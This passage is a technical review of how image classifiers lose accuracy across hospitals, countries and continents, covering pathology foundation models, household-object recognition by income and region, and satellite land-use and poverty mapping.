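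where mₛ,c is 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise, nₛ,f is the number of its patients in class f, N_f is the total in that class, and k is the number of folds.

For example, suppose hospital A has 30 patients with a mutation and 20 without, B has 10 and 40, C has 25 and 30, and D has 15 and 30. Each of two folds would ideally have 40 patients with the mutation and 60 without. Pairing A with B and C with D achieves this, for an error of zero. Pairing A with C and B with D gives 55 and 50 in one fold and 25 and 70 in the other, for an error of 650.

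When no hospital's slides appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC was lower by an average of 0.069 across 58 traits than under a random split. Of the 56 traits that networks could predict under a random split, they could no longer predict 20 better than chance. The table shows some of the larger drops.

| Trait | Cancer | AUC, random split | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
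| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumor | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Scores fell much less for traits that pathologists can see in the tissue. The score for grading head and neck tumors did not fall, and the score for distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer barely fell. Several mutations also remained predictable, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. Stain correction reduced the share of traits lost from 36% to between 18% and 27%.

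Some of the drops may have other causes. A few of the mutations are rare, which makes their scores noisy, and the colorectal data came from too few hospitals to balance every fold. Keeping hospitals apart can also hide a real biological pattern that appears at only one of them. The ancestry result has more direct support. At the University of Chicago, the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, networks trained with a random split more often mislabeled tissue from patients with European ancestry as African. This error would be expected if the networks relied on the hospital, but the test included only three such patients.

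### Tumor detection at a new hospital

Camelyon17, a tumor-detection task in the WILDS benchmarks, uses images from five hospitals. A network must decide whether a small patch of lymph node contains breast cancer. The training set has 302,436 patches, but they come from just 30 slides at three hospitals, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The out-of-distribution test uses ten slides from another hospital. Koh and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training were about 93% accurate in-distribution and 70% accurate out-of-distribution.

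The gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because the in-distribution test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, while the new hospital's patches come from new slides as well as a new laboratory. Tumor frequency doesn't explain the drop, since half the patches in each set contain a tumor. But it's impossible to tell from the two scores whether the networks had relied on a spurious cue or just hadn't been trained on tissue with the new hospital's colors.

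In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models on Camelyon patches from two hospitals. A simple classifier built on the models' outputs recognized tumors at these familiar hospitals with 93% to 99% accuracy. The same outputs could also be used to identify which hospital a patch came from, with 91% to 100% accuracy.

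### Do foundation models group slides by hospital?

A pathology foundation model learns from a large collection of unlabeled slides to convert each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. Developers can then train a small classifier on these features for a particular diagnosis. Because the slides are unlabeled, the foundation model learns whatever patterns recur in them, including stain and scanner differences.

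The features place each tile at a point in a mathematical space, where tiles the model treats as similar lie close together. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used these distances to measure whether ten models grouped TCGA tiles by cancer type or by hospital. They found each tile's 50 nearest neighbors. Their robustness index is the total number of neighbors with the same cancer type, across all tiles, divided by the total number from the same hospital. If 30 of every 50 neighbors shared the cancer type and 40 shared the hospital, the index would be 0.75.

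Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Simple classifiers trained on the models' features identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. This comparison is somewhat unfair because some tiles may not contain enough information to identify the cancer.

The original index has a weakness: a neighbor that shares both the cancer type and the hospital counts in both totals, so it pulls the ratio toward 1 without showing which similarity mattered. PathoROB, a benchmark that de Jong helped develop, counts only two kinds of neighbor:

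- SO neighbors have the same biology but come from another hospital.
- OS neighbors have other biology but come from the same hospital.

The revised index is SO / (SO + OS), with both counts summed over all tiles. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means the two counts are equal. For a tumor tile from hospital A, a tumor tile from hospital B adds to SO and raises the score, while a normal tile from hospital A adds to OS and lowers it. Tiles from the same slide don't count.

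According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the average scores of the 20 models in PathoROB ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Scores also depend heavily on the tissue and the hospitals. The table shows eight of the models that Grisi and colleagues tested.

| Model | Slides used in pretraining | Lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Four cancers (TCGA) | Esophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.960 |
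| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.954 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.951 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.515 | 0.711 | 0.916 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.898 | 0.943 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.375 | 0.683 | 0.707 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.019 | 0.550 | 0.741 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 0.013 | 0.577 | 0.624 |

Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on the lymph node tiles, which means that for every neighbor with the same tissue type from another hospital, a tile had about 50 with a different tissue type from the same hospital. Tumor detection using the model's features was still 95% accurate, because most of a tile's nearest neighbors shared both its tissue type and its hospital. A model can therefore be highly accurate at familiar hospitals even if its features are organized mainly by hospital.

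Those neighbors also expose a flaw in the revised index, which ignores them. With the 11 nearest neighbors used for Camelyon, between 54% and 90% of tiles had no neighbor of either counted kind, so the index was based on the rest. Grisi and colleagues devised an alternative that scores every tile. It takes the average distance to the five nearest neighbors of each kind, then computes

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

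A positive score means that a tile is closer to matching tissue from another hospital than to different tissue from the same hospital. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, so the flaw matters little for comparing them. The new measure also shows how many tiles are vulnerable. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 13% of lymph node tiles scored zero or below, compared with 99% for Hibou-L.

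### Whether more pretraining data helped

Across PathoROB's 20 models, those pretrained on more data tended to be more robust; *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69. But the number of slides doesn't reliably predict how robust a particular model will be. Hibou-L was pretrained on more than 80 times as many slides as Midnight-12k and scored lower on all three datasets. Midnight-12k was trained only on TCGA, which may have helped it on the TCGA tiles, but it also outscored Hibou-L on the other two datasets.

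Comparing successive versions of the same model also gives mixed results. UNI2-h was trained on at least three times as many slides as UNI, and its Camelyon score was 0.515, compared with 0.108. Phikon-v2 was trained on almost ten times as many as Phikon, but both scored below 0.02. Developers usually changed the model's size and training method at the same time, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the data.

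Variety in the training data may matter more than quantity. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped create PathoROB, reports that the best performers were larger models trained on more diverse data and models also trained on text. CONCH, which was trained with image captions, fits this pattern. The benefits of a larger network are less clear. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that medium-sized models were at least as robust as larger ones, and *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and robustness.

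### Effects on diagnosis

A model can represent which hospital a tile came from without harming a diagnosis, as long as the classifier built on it ignores that information. To test whether the information contributed to errors, De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors in the model's representation. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbors came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, which had tiles from all five hospitals, so a model unaffected by the hospital would draw about 20% of those neighbors from the tile's own hospital. The share was higher for every model, and was over 95% for Phikon-v2's closest misleading neighbors.

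Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's features while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to perfect, much as Zech and colleagues had varied pneumonia rates. They kept the size of the training set and the overall numbers from each hospital and diagnosis the same. Models with higher robustness scores lost less accuracy on balanced test data from the training hospitals, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 for the PathoROB index. The correlations were weaker at new hospitals, at 0.65 to 0.84, probably because accuracy there also depends on how well a model handles unfamiliar slides.

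A similar experiment on prostate biopsies tested four models that analyze whole slides. Averaged over all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy at the training hospitals. These figures show how vulnerable a model is when its training data are badly unbalanced, and a tool trained on balanced data would lose less. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

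### Training the signature out

Recent work has made foundation models much less sensitive to the laboratory. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, trained ten models further and raised their average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this training, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node tiles clustered by hospital, with no relationship to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterward, they clustered by cancer status and had almost no relationship to the hospitals, none of which had supplied images for the additional training. Average performance on slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, also improved for all ten models. The researchers did not publish their training method, so others cannot reproduce it.

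*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset in which closely matched slices of 46 human tissues were stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. During training, the model is given a tile and must find the same spot in the tissue among hundreds of tiles with a different stain or scanner. These candidates all share one stain and scanner, so the model has to match the tissue itself.

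SPECTRA raised the PathoROB score of all seven models tested, most of them to about 0.9. The researchers used that score to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the gains slightly. But the models also improved at classifying slides from a separate cancer archive, so the benefit extended beyond that score. However, several models' predicted probabilities became less reliable.

Even without such training, some models cope well with a change of stain. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on sarcomas, cancers of soft tissue, and found that several foundation models still performed well under controlled changes in stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is consistent with the PathoROB results, because PathoROB tests whether a classifier learns to associate a laboratory with a diagnosis,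 not whether it can handle an unfamiliar appearance.

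## Household objects photographed in richer and poorer countries

A country can be an environment, like a hospital or a laboratory. Kitchens, bathrooms and the things in them differ between countries, and between rich and poor households within a country. Many image classifiers learn what a stove or a bar of soap looks like mainly from photographs taken in a few rich countries, and they do worse on photographs from poorer homes. These errors are harder to attribute to misleading cues than the errors in the X-ray cases, because the objects change along with their surroundings.

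### Where the training photographs come from

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labeled web images, has long been a standard source of training and test data for image classifiers. Open Images, released in 2016, has about 9 million. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and accompanying text to work out which countries the images came from.

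| Country | Share of located ImageNet images | Share of located Open Images images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images photographs whose locations could be determined. These were only about 2 million of the dataset's 9 million photographs, and the share was smaller for ImageNet, so the true proportions may be somewhat different.

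To test whether the imbalance mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of people from their own communities. Classifiers trained on either collection were less confident about bridegrooms in these images than about those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labeled the bridegrooms in the Hyderabad workers' images as chain mail.

Language adds to the imbalance. Developers usually build a collection by searching the web for English words, and a search for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns pictures that look quite different from those for the English word. Newer collections have similar problems. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions in three large collections used to train current models and found that they cover some regions of the world much better than others. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues,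 2025) describes a Google model whose training data span 109 languages, but 90% of its image-text pairs come from English web pages.

### Commercial systems in 2019

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects and rooms, labeled with each household's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used 20,455 of these photographs, from 264 homes in 54 countries, to test recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with one research model. Human judges counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the photograph's label.

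All six systems did better on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Accuracy also rose with income among the photographs from India alone, so differences between countries do not explain the whole pattern. The scores date from February 2019, and the services may have changed since.

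Two photographs of soap show why the cause of such errors is hard to isolate. All five commercial services labeled soap in a Nepalese home as food, including cheese, bread and a burger. For soap in a British home, three returned labels for a sink or faucet, and IBM's returned one for a soap dispenser. The British photograph showed a different kind of container and also a bathroom. A system could have failed on the Nepalese photograph because it relied on the presence of a sink, because its training data rarely included soap in that form, or both. The British labels suggest that the surroundings mattered, since most described the bathroom rather than the soap.

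Some of the errors came from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a photograph labeled "refrigerator" may show pots that a poorer family uses to keep food cool. A system that answered "pot" would have been marked wrong even though it had identified the object correctly.

### Whether better models closed the gap

Image classifiers have become much more accurate since 2012 on ImageNet and on harder tests derived from it. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) evaluated 98 models to find out whether that progress carried over to ordinary homes. The models ranged from small, older networks to CLIP, a vision-language model that learns from images paired with text and can match a photograph to a written label.

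Progress was measured by plotting each model's accuracy on a test against its accuracy on ImageNet and fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of percentage points gained on the test for each percentage point gained on ImageNet.

| Test | Slope |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1.37 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (artistic renderings) | 1.50 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 1.46 |
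| Dollar Street | 0.53 |

The average rate of improvement on the three robustness tests was 1.44, about 2.7 times the rate on Dollar Street. Doing well on drawings and odd backgrounds was therefore a poor guide to how much a model had improved on photographs from homes around the world.

The geographic gap here is the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions, which in practice meant accuracy in Europe minus accuracy in Africa. On Dollar Street, it grew from 5.4 percentage points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

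The tripling overstates the problem, because a model that recognizes very little in any region cannot have a large gap between regions. If one model is right about 10% of European photographs and 5% of African ones, and a better model is right about 40% and 20%, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 although the ratio is the same. The increase is also much smaller when the weakest models are left out. ResNets, a widely used older family of networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, a second global collection, accuracy rose at similar rates in every region. On both collections, however, better ImageNet scores did not reliably shrink the gap.

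The scoring may also have widened the gap. Many of the models could output only ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the researchers had to match Dollar Street's categories to those. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists the matches, which include "soap dispenser" for soap, "tile roof" for a ceiling and "day bed" for a bed. A model that recognized a bar of soap had no correct label for it, and this probably lowered scores most for homes whose belongings least resembled those in ImageNet.

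Richards and colleagues also retrained only the final layer of one network on Dollar Street photographs. Its accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Part of that improvement must come from learning Dollar Street's own labels. But the gap also fell on GeoDE, from 4.9 points to 1.6, even though none of the training images came from GeoDE. The network's features seem to have held most of the information needed to recognize objects in African homes, but the network lacked labeled examples of them.

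### How much comes from the surroundings

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, divide geographic shift into three parts. Under their assumptions, the probability of an image and its label is

P × P(object | label) × P(label).

Photographs of household objects from richer and poorer countries can differ in three ways. In a context shift, the object's surroundings change, such as when soap appears away from a sink. In a design shift, the object itself changes, such as when soap comes in bars instead of bottles. The class frequencies can also change. Only a context shift can turn the background into a misleading cue.

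They trained a ResNet on photographs of 600 kinds of object from the United States or from Asia, and tested it on both.

| Trained on | Accuracy, US photographs | Accuracy, Asian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| US photographs | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Asian photographs | 40.4% | 60.4% |

The model trained on Asian photographs scored higher on Asian photographs than the American model did on American ones, so the Asian photographs were not harder in themselves. Balancing the number of images in each category reduced the American model's drop from 19.4 points to 15.4. Category frequencies therefore explain roughly a fifth of the drop, though balancing also meant discarding about a quarter of the categories. For scenes, such as kitchens and markets, balancing reduced the drop from 20.1 points to 12.9.

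The pattern across categories suggests that context and design both contribute to the remaining 15 points, though Kalluri and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes. Accuracy fell considerably for animals, which look much the same on both continents but live in different habitats. It also fell for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose designs vary. It fell least for foods such as ice cream and bottled water, whose design and context vary little. Saliency maps showed individual errors of both kinds. In one, the model focused on the background of a kitchen and labeled the kitchen an art studio. In another, it focused on an oil lamp and labeled it a bouquet.

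It may not be possible to separate the effects of background and object design precisely in photographs like these. The formula assumes that, for a given label, the background is independent of the object's design. That assumption fails here because poverty affects both. A family without a bathroom, for example, is also likely to buy a different kind of soap.

Another approach is to make the object more prominent. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. They told participants to photograph each object in good light, with nothing in front of it, and to make it fill at least a quarter of the picture. The resulting dataset has 61,940 photographs. CLIP was 85.8% accurate on those from Europe and 78.7% accurate on those from Africa, while a classifier trained on ImageNet was 69.9% and 62.7% accurate, respectively.

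A gap of about 7 points remained even when the object was clear and prominent. Differences in the objects probably explain much of it. CLIP recognized 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and the collection includes many one- and two-burner stoves of a kind rare in ImageNet. It recognized over 88% of fences in Europe and about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. However, background could still fill up to three quarters of each picture.

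Richards and colleagues found Europe–Africa gaps about a third as large on GeoDE as on Dollar Street, at 5.0 points rather than 14.5 for ResNets and 6.5 rather than 17.0 for the best CLIP model. The two collections cover different objects and, probably, different kinds of household, so the smaller gaps are not clear evidence that GeoDE's tighter framing removed a misleading background. More than half of Dollar Street's African photographs come from low-income homes, and none of its European ones do, so its Europe–Africa gap is partly a gap between rich and poor. GeoDE's contributors, by contrast, all had a phone and paid work through an app.

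The most detailed evidence comes from Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical photographs of the same object and marked what was different, choosing from 16 factors such as shape, texture, lighting and background. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

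[P(factor | model error) − P(factor)] / P(factor).

A ratio of 1 means that a factor was twice as common among a model's errors as among all photographs. For low-income homes, CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with texture, partly blocked objects and dark lighting. Texture is usually a property of the object itself, while blocking and darkness make any object harder to see. Annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Background was strongly associated with errors mainly in particular categories. In African photographs of bathrooms and showers, the background factor was more than twice as common among errors as overall.

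This suggests that the object, more than its surroundings, is the main cause, but the measure is biased against common factors. The ratio cannot exceed 1/P(factor) − 1, so a factor marked in half of all photographs can score at most 1, while one marked in a tenth can score up to 9. Background was among the three factors that annotators marked most often, so its maximum possible score was lower than texture's. The typical photographs were also ones that a standard network had classified correctly with the most confidence, which makes it less surprising that differences from them were associated with errors.

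A follow-up test found only modest evidence that texture was a cause. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs with an unusual texture, the ordinary model's accuracy was 25.2% and the other's was 29.3%. But when Richards and colleagues tested such training on all of Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa was slightly larger with the training (16.2 points) than without it (15.2 points).

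None of these studies removed the background from the photographs, as Vyskočil and Picek did with camera-trap images, or tested how well the background alone predicts the label. The background is a plausible partial cause of the gap, with clear examples in bathrooms and animal habitats, but without such tests nobody can say how many points of the gap it accounts for.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

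The gap has narrowed somewhat for models trained on images alone. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results by region and income for three such models, using an established Dollar Street protocol. Its scores cannot be compared with those of Richards and colleagues, who scored answers differently.

| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap | Low income | High income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 points | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 points |
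| DINOv2 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 points | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 points |
| DINOv3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 points | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 points |

The relative gap in error rates between Africa and Europe has not narrowed. SEERv2 was wrong 2.4 times as often on African photographs as on European ones, and DINOv3 was wrong 2.5 times as often. Accuracy in Europe now has little room to rise, and this by itself tends to shrink the gap in percentage points.

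Vision-language models have become more accurate on average, but there is no good evidence that the gap between regions has closed. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports an average error on GeoDE of 6.0% for a model trained on one billion images, 4.9% with ten billion and 4.8% with a hundred billion. CLIP's error in the 2023 study was about 17%. These averages could still be consistent with a difference between regions, and going from ten billion to a hundred billion images barely reduced the average error.

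Differences by income persist in newer vision-language models, and some of them come from the words used as labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used language models to identify the object in each Dollar Street photograph, and found that it did not match the label in about 38% of cases. For example, a photograph labeled "bed" might show a straw mat. The researchers then had CLIP search for photographs using a description of what the object does, such as "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", instead of its name. This reduced the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points. SigLIP 2, a newer model, also had a substantial gap, which the descriptions reduced by 11 points.

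Describing the function also lowered overall recall, which can narrow the gap between richer and poorer homes without improving results for either. CLIP sometimes returned plates and cutlery when given a description of something that washes them. Combining the name with the function worked better, raising recall markedly for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones. Since the photographs were the same throughout, this part of the gap came from how well the words matched the objects, and removing a background cue would not fix it.

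*STAMP* (2026), which tests a method for predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar data, also gives little sign that the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes is closing on its own. On Dollar Street, the models the method ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but their advantage was larger on photographs from richer homes. The test used 1,600 photographs from households with $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest homes, where the 2019 systems had done worst.

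## Satellite images classified across continents

Satellite images show little of a building except its roof, so a classifier that has to tell a shopping mall from a factory also relies on the surroundings, such as parking lots, roads and vegetation. Both the buildings and their surroundings differ between continents. When a classifier loses accuracy in another region, it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible.

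### What changes between regions

Core features and contextual cues are harder to separate here than in a photo of a cow on grass. The label describes how people use a piece of land, so a mall's parking lot is arguably part of the mall. The color of the soil or the street grid of the next neighborhood is more clearly context.

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) point out in *OT on the Map* that houses in the United States and Egypt look different from above because of architecture, city planning and the natural environment. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025) adds climate, economic development and settlement patterns to these causes. Most of them affect both a building and its surroundings, much as poverty affects both the soap and the bathroom in ground-level photographs.

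Images of the same ground can also differ because of the sensor, the season or the atmosphere. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* describes flood-mapping models trained on 10-meter-resolution images. They did very poorly on uncalibrated images from another satellite's camera, which had a resolution of about one kilometer. Misleading cues aren't needed to explain this failure, because the new images lacked most of the detail the models had learned to use.

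### Accuracy by region and year

The Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of high-resolution satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. Koh and colleagues adapted it for WILDS, where a model classifies each color image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. One test set has 11,327 images from the same years, and another has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

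The benchmark tests whether a model stays accurate over time, and whether it does so equally well in each region. No location appears in both the training and test sets, but all five regions appear in every set, so the model is never tested on an unfamiliar continent.

A network with ordinary training was 59.7% accurate on the older test images and 53.0% on the newer ones. Accuracy fell by a few points in most regions, but by more than half in Africa.

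| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 points |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 points |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 points |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 points |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 points |

Africa was the second-best region in the older test, although researchers usually quote the 32.3% as evidence that satellite classifiers do badly there. A network that had only learned what buildings look like in Europe and the Americas should have done badly on African images from both periods. The older African score varied by 2.6 points between training runs, the most of any region in that test, but this is far too little to explain the difference between the two periods.

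Koh and colleagues trained another network on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 or later. Its worst-region accuracy on the newer test was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the first network. The first network therefore did poorly because it lacked recent examples, not because the newer images were too difficult to classify, although the second network's worst-region accuracy was still 8 points lower on the newer test than on the older one.

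The mix of categories probably explains some of Africa's low score. The African images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from other regions. Koh and colleagues also suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over those years. They considered whether a new sensor was the cause, since the WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping when those images were introduced.

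These results show that recent African images differed from the training images in a way that affected classification, but not that the classifiers relied on a misleading cue. The difference could lie in the buildings, their surroundings or the mix of categories. Koh and colleagues did not test buildings with their surroundings removed, as researchers have done with radar images of military vehicles, or check whether the surroundings alone predict the label.

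### Whether more images would help

Africa had few training images, but that alone does not explain its low score. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that Oceania had even fewer, and Oceania had the highest accuracy in both tests. Koh and colleagues suspect that Oceania's infrastructure resembles that of regions with plenty of data. If so, a region's own image count matters less than whether images from other regions can make up for the missing ones.

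Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, put more weight on the scarcity of data from some regions, naming Africa and Oceania as underrepresented. They built a large dataset, Domain Shift across Geographic Regions (DSGR), and used it to compare training methods designed to carry over to new environments, with training data from one region or from several. The recent methods all performed similarly poorly. Ordinary training outperformed all of them when it started from CLIP.

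DSGR and FMoW thus give different impressions of Oceania, but both support the finding about training methods. On FMoW, with each year as an environment, Koh and colleagues tried three methods that either penalize a network for treating environments differently or give more weight to the worst one. Worst-region accuracy was between 30.0% and 31.7%, slightly below the 32.3% from ordinary training. Their failure is weak evidence against a misleading cue, because the same methods also failed on most of the other WILDS benchmarks.

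A stronger pretrained model raises accuracy everywhere without closing the gap between the average and the worst region. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports that a version of CLIP with ordinary training reached 67.1% accuracy on the newer FMoW images overall and 47.6% in the worst region. The worst-region accuracy was about 15 points higher than that of the network Koh and colleagues used, but the gap was still 19.5 points, compared with 20.7 for the earlier network.

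### Telling the classifier where it is

Satellite images usually come with coordinates, which most classifiers ignore. Crasto and Rolf used them to let a model interpret the same visual features differently in different places. The version that worked best on FMoW has these steps:

1. An image encoder, here CLIP, converts the picture into features.
2. A location encoder does the same for the latitude and longitude. It builds on GeoCLIP, a model pretrained to match photographs from the website Flickr with the places where people took them.
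3. During training, a small extra network has to guess the continent from the location features. Its error counts toward the total: loss = classification error + 0.2 × continent error. This pushes the location features to reflect the continents without forcing sharp borders between them. The extra network is not needed after training.
4. The model has a separate classifier, or head, for each continent. All of them score the image features, and the location features determine how much each head counts.

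The final score for a label is

Σ over continents j of βⱼ(location) × hⱼ(image),

where hⱼ is the score from continent j's head and βⱼ is its weight. Suppose that an image from Cairo gives the African head a weight of 0.6 and the Asian head 0.4. If the African head scores "single home" at 0.7 and the Asian head scores it at 0.2, the combined score is 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50. A model that knew only the continent could not borrow from the Asian head in this way.

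Worst-group accuracy rose to 55.8%, four points above the previous best on the WILDS leaderboard (51.8%). Average accuracy was 66.6%, about the same as with ordinary training. When Crasto and Rolf replaced the coordinates with plain continent labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Leaving out the continent-guessing step lowered it by 1.8 points.

The method keeps the contextual cues and adds another, the location, which it uses to reinterpret the rest. This resembles the third method that Eastwood and colleagues tested, which re-learned what a cue meant in the new environment instead of discarding it.

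Some visual features may indicate different categories on different continents, which would explain the improvement. A simpler possible explanation is that coordinates also indicate which categories are common in a place, and this alone could raise accuracy. Crasto and Rolf tested a version in which location could only raise or lower each category's score, regardless of the image. It reached 50.9%, so adjusting for the mix of categories seems to account for only part of the gain. The rest could still come from differences in the buildings themselves, which the separate heads can learn as easily as differences in the surroundings.

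### Urban appearance as a sign of wealth

The evidence for a misleading cue is much stronger in poverty mapping. Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive, and many African countries go four years or more between them. Researchers therefore train models on surveyed places to predict wealth from satellite images, then apply them where no survey exists. Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used maps made this way to direct aid.

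PovertyMap, another WILDS benchmark, covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. The task is to predict an index of household assets from Landsat satellite images and a layer showing the brightness of lights at night. Each pixel covers a square 30 meters wide, which is larger than most houses, so the images don't show individual homes in detail. A model has to rely on things like the extent of a settlement, the surrounding farmland and the lights.

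Koh and colleagues measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They tested on countries absent from the training data and repeated the test with five different sets of countries.

| Test countries | All places | Urban places | Rural places |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Not in the training data | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

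The benchmark's official score for each test is the lower of the urban and rural correlations, and this score averaged 0.45 in new countries. A model that looks reliable for a whole country is therefore much less useful for comparing one village with another.

A model can produce this pattern by recognizing cities. Suppose half of a country's places are urban and half are rural, the average urban place is two units richer than the average rural one, and wealth within each group has a standard deviation of one unit. The total variance of wealth is then 2, half between the two groups and half within them. The predictions of a model that can only tell urban from rural would have a correlation with wealth of √(1/2) = 0.71 across the country and zero within each group.

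However, the correlation would also fall somewhat for a model that did not rely on urban appearance. If a model measures each place's wealth with random error, its correlation is √(V/(V + E)), where V is the variance of wealth and E is the variance of the error. An error variance of 1.29 gives 0.78 across the country, as in PovertyMap. Within each half, V is only 1, so the correlation falls to 0.66. The rural figure of 0.46 is well below that, which suggests that the actual model depended partly on recognizing cities. The comparison is rough because the true gap between urban and rural wealth varies by country.

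Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this dependence more directly in ten countries. For each country, they trained one model to predict wealth from satellite images and another to predict only whether a place was urban. Then they checked how well each model's output ranked places by actual wealth.

| Country | Rank correlation with wealth, wealth model | Rank correlation with wealth, urban model |
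|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |

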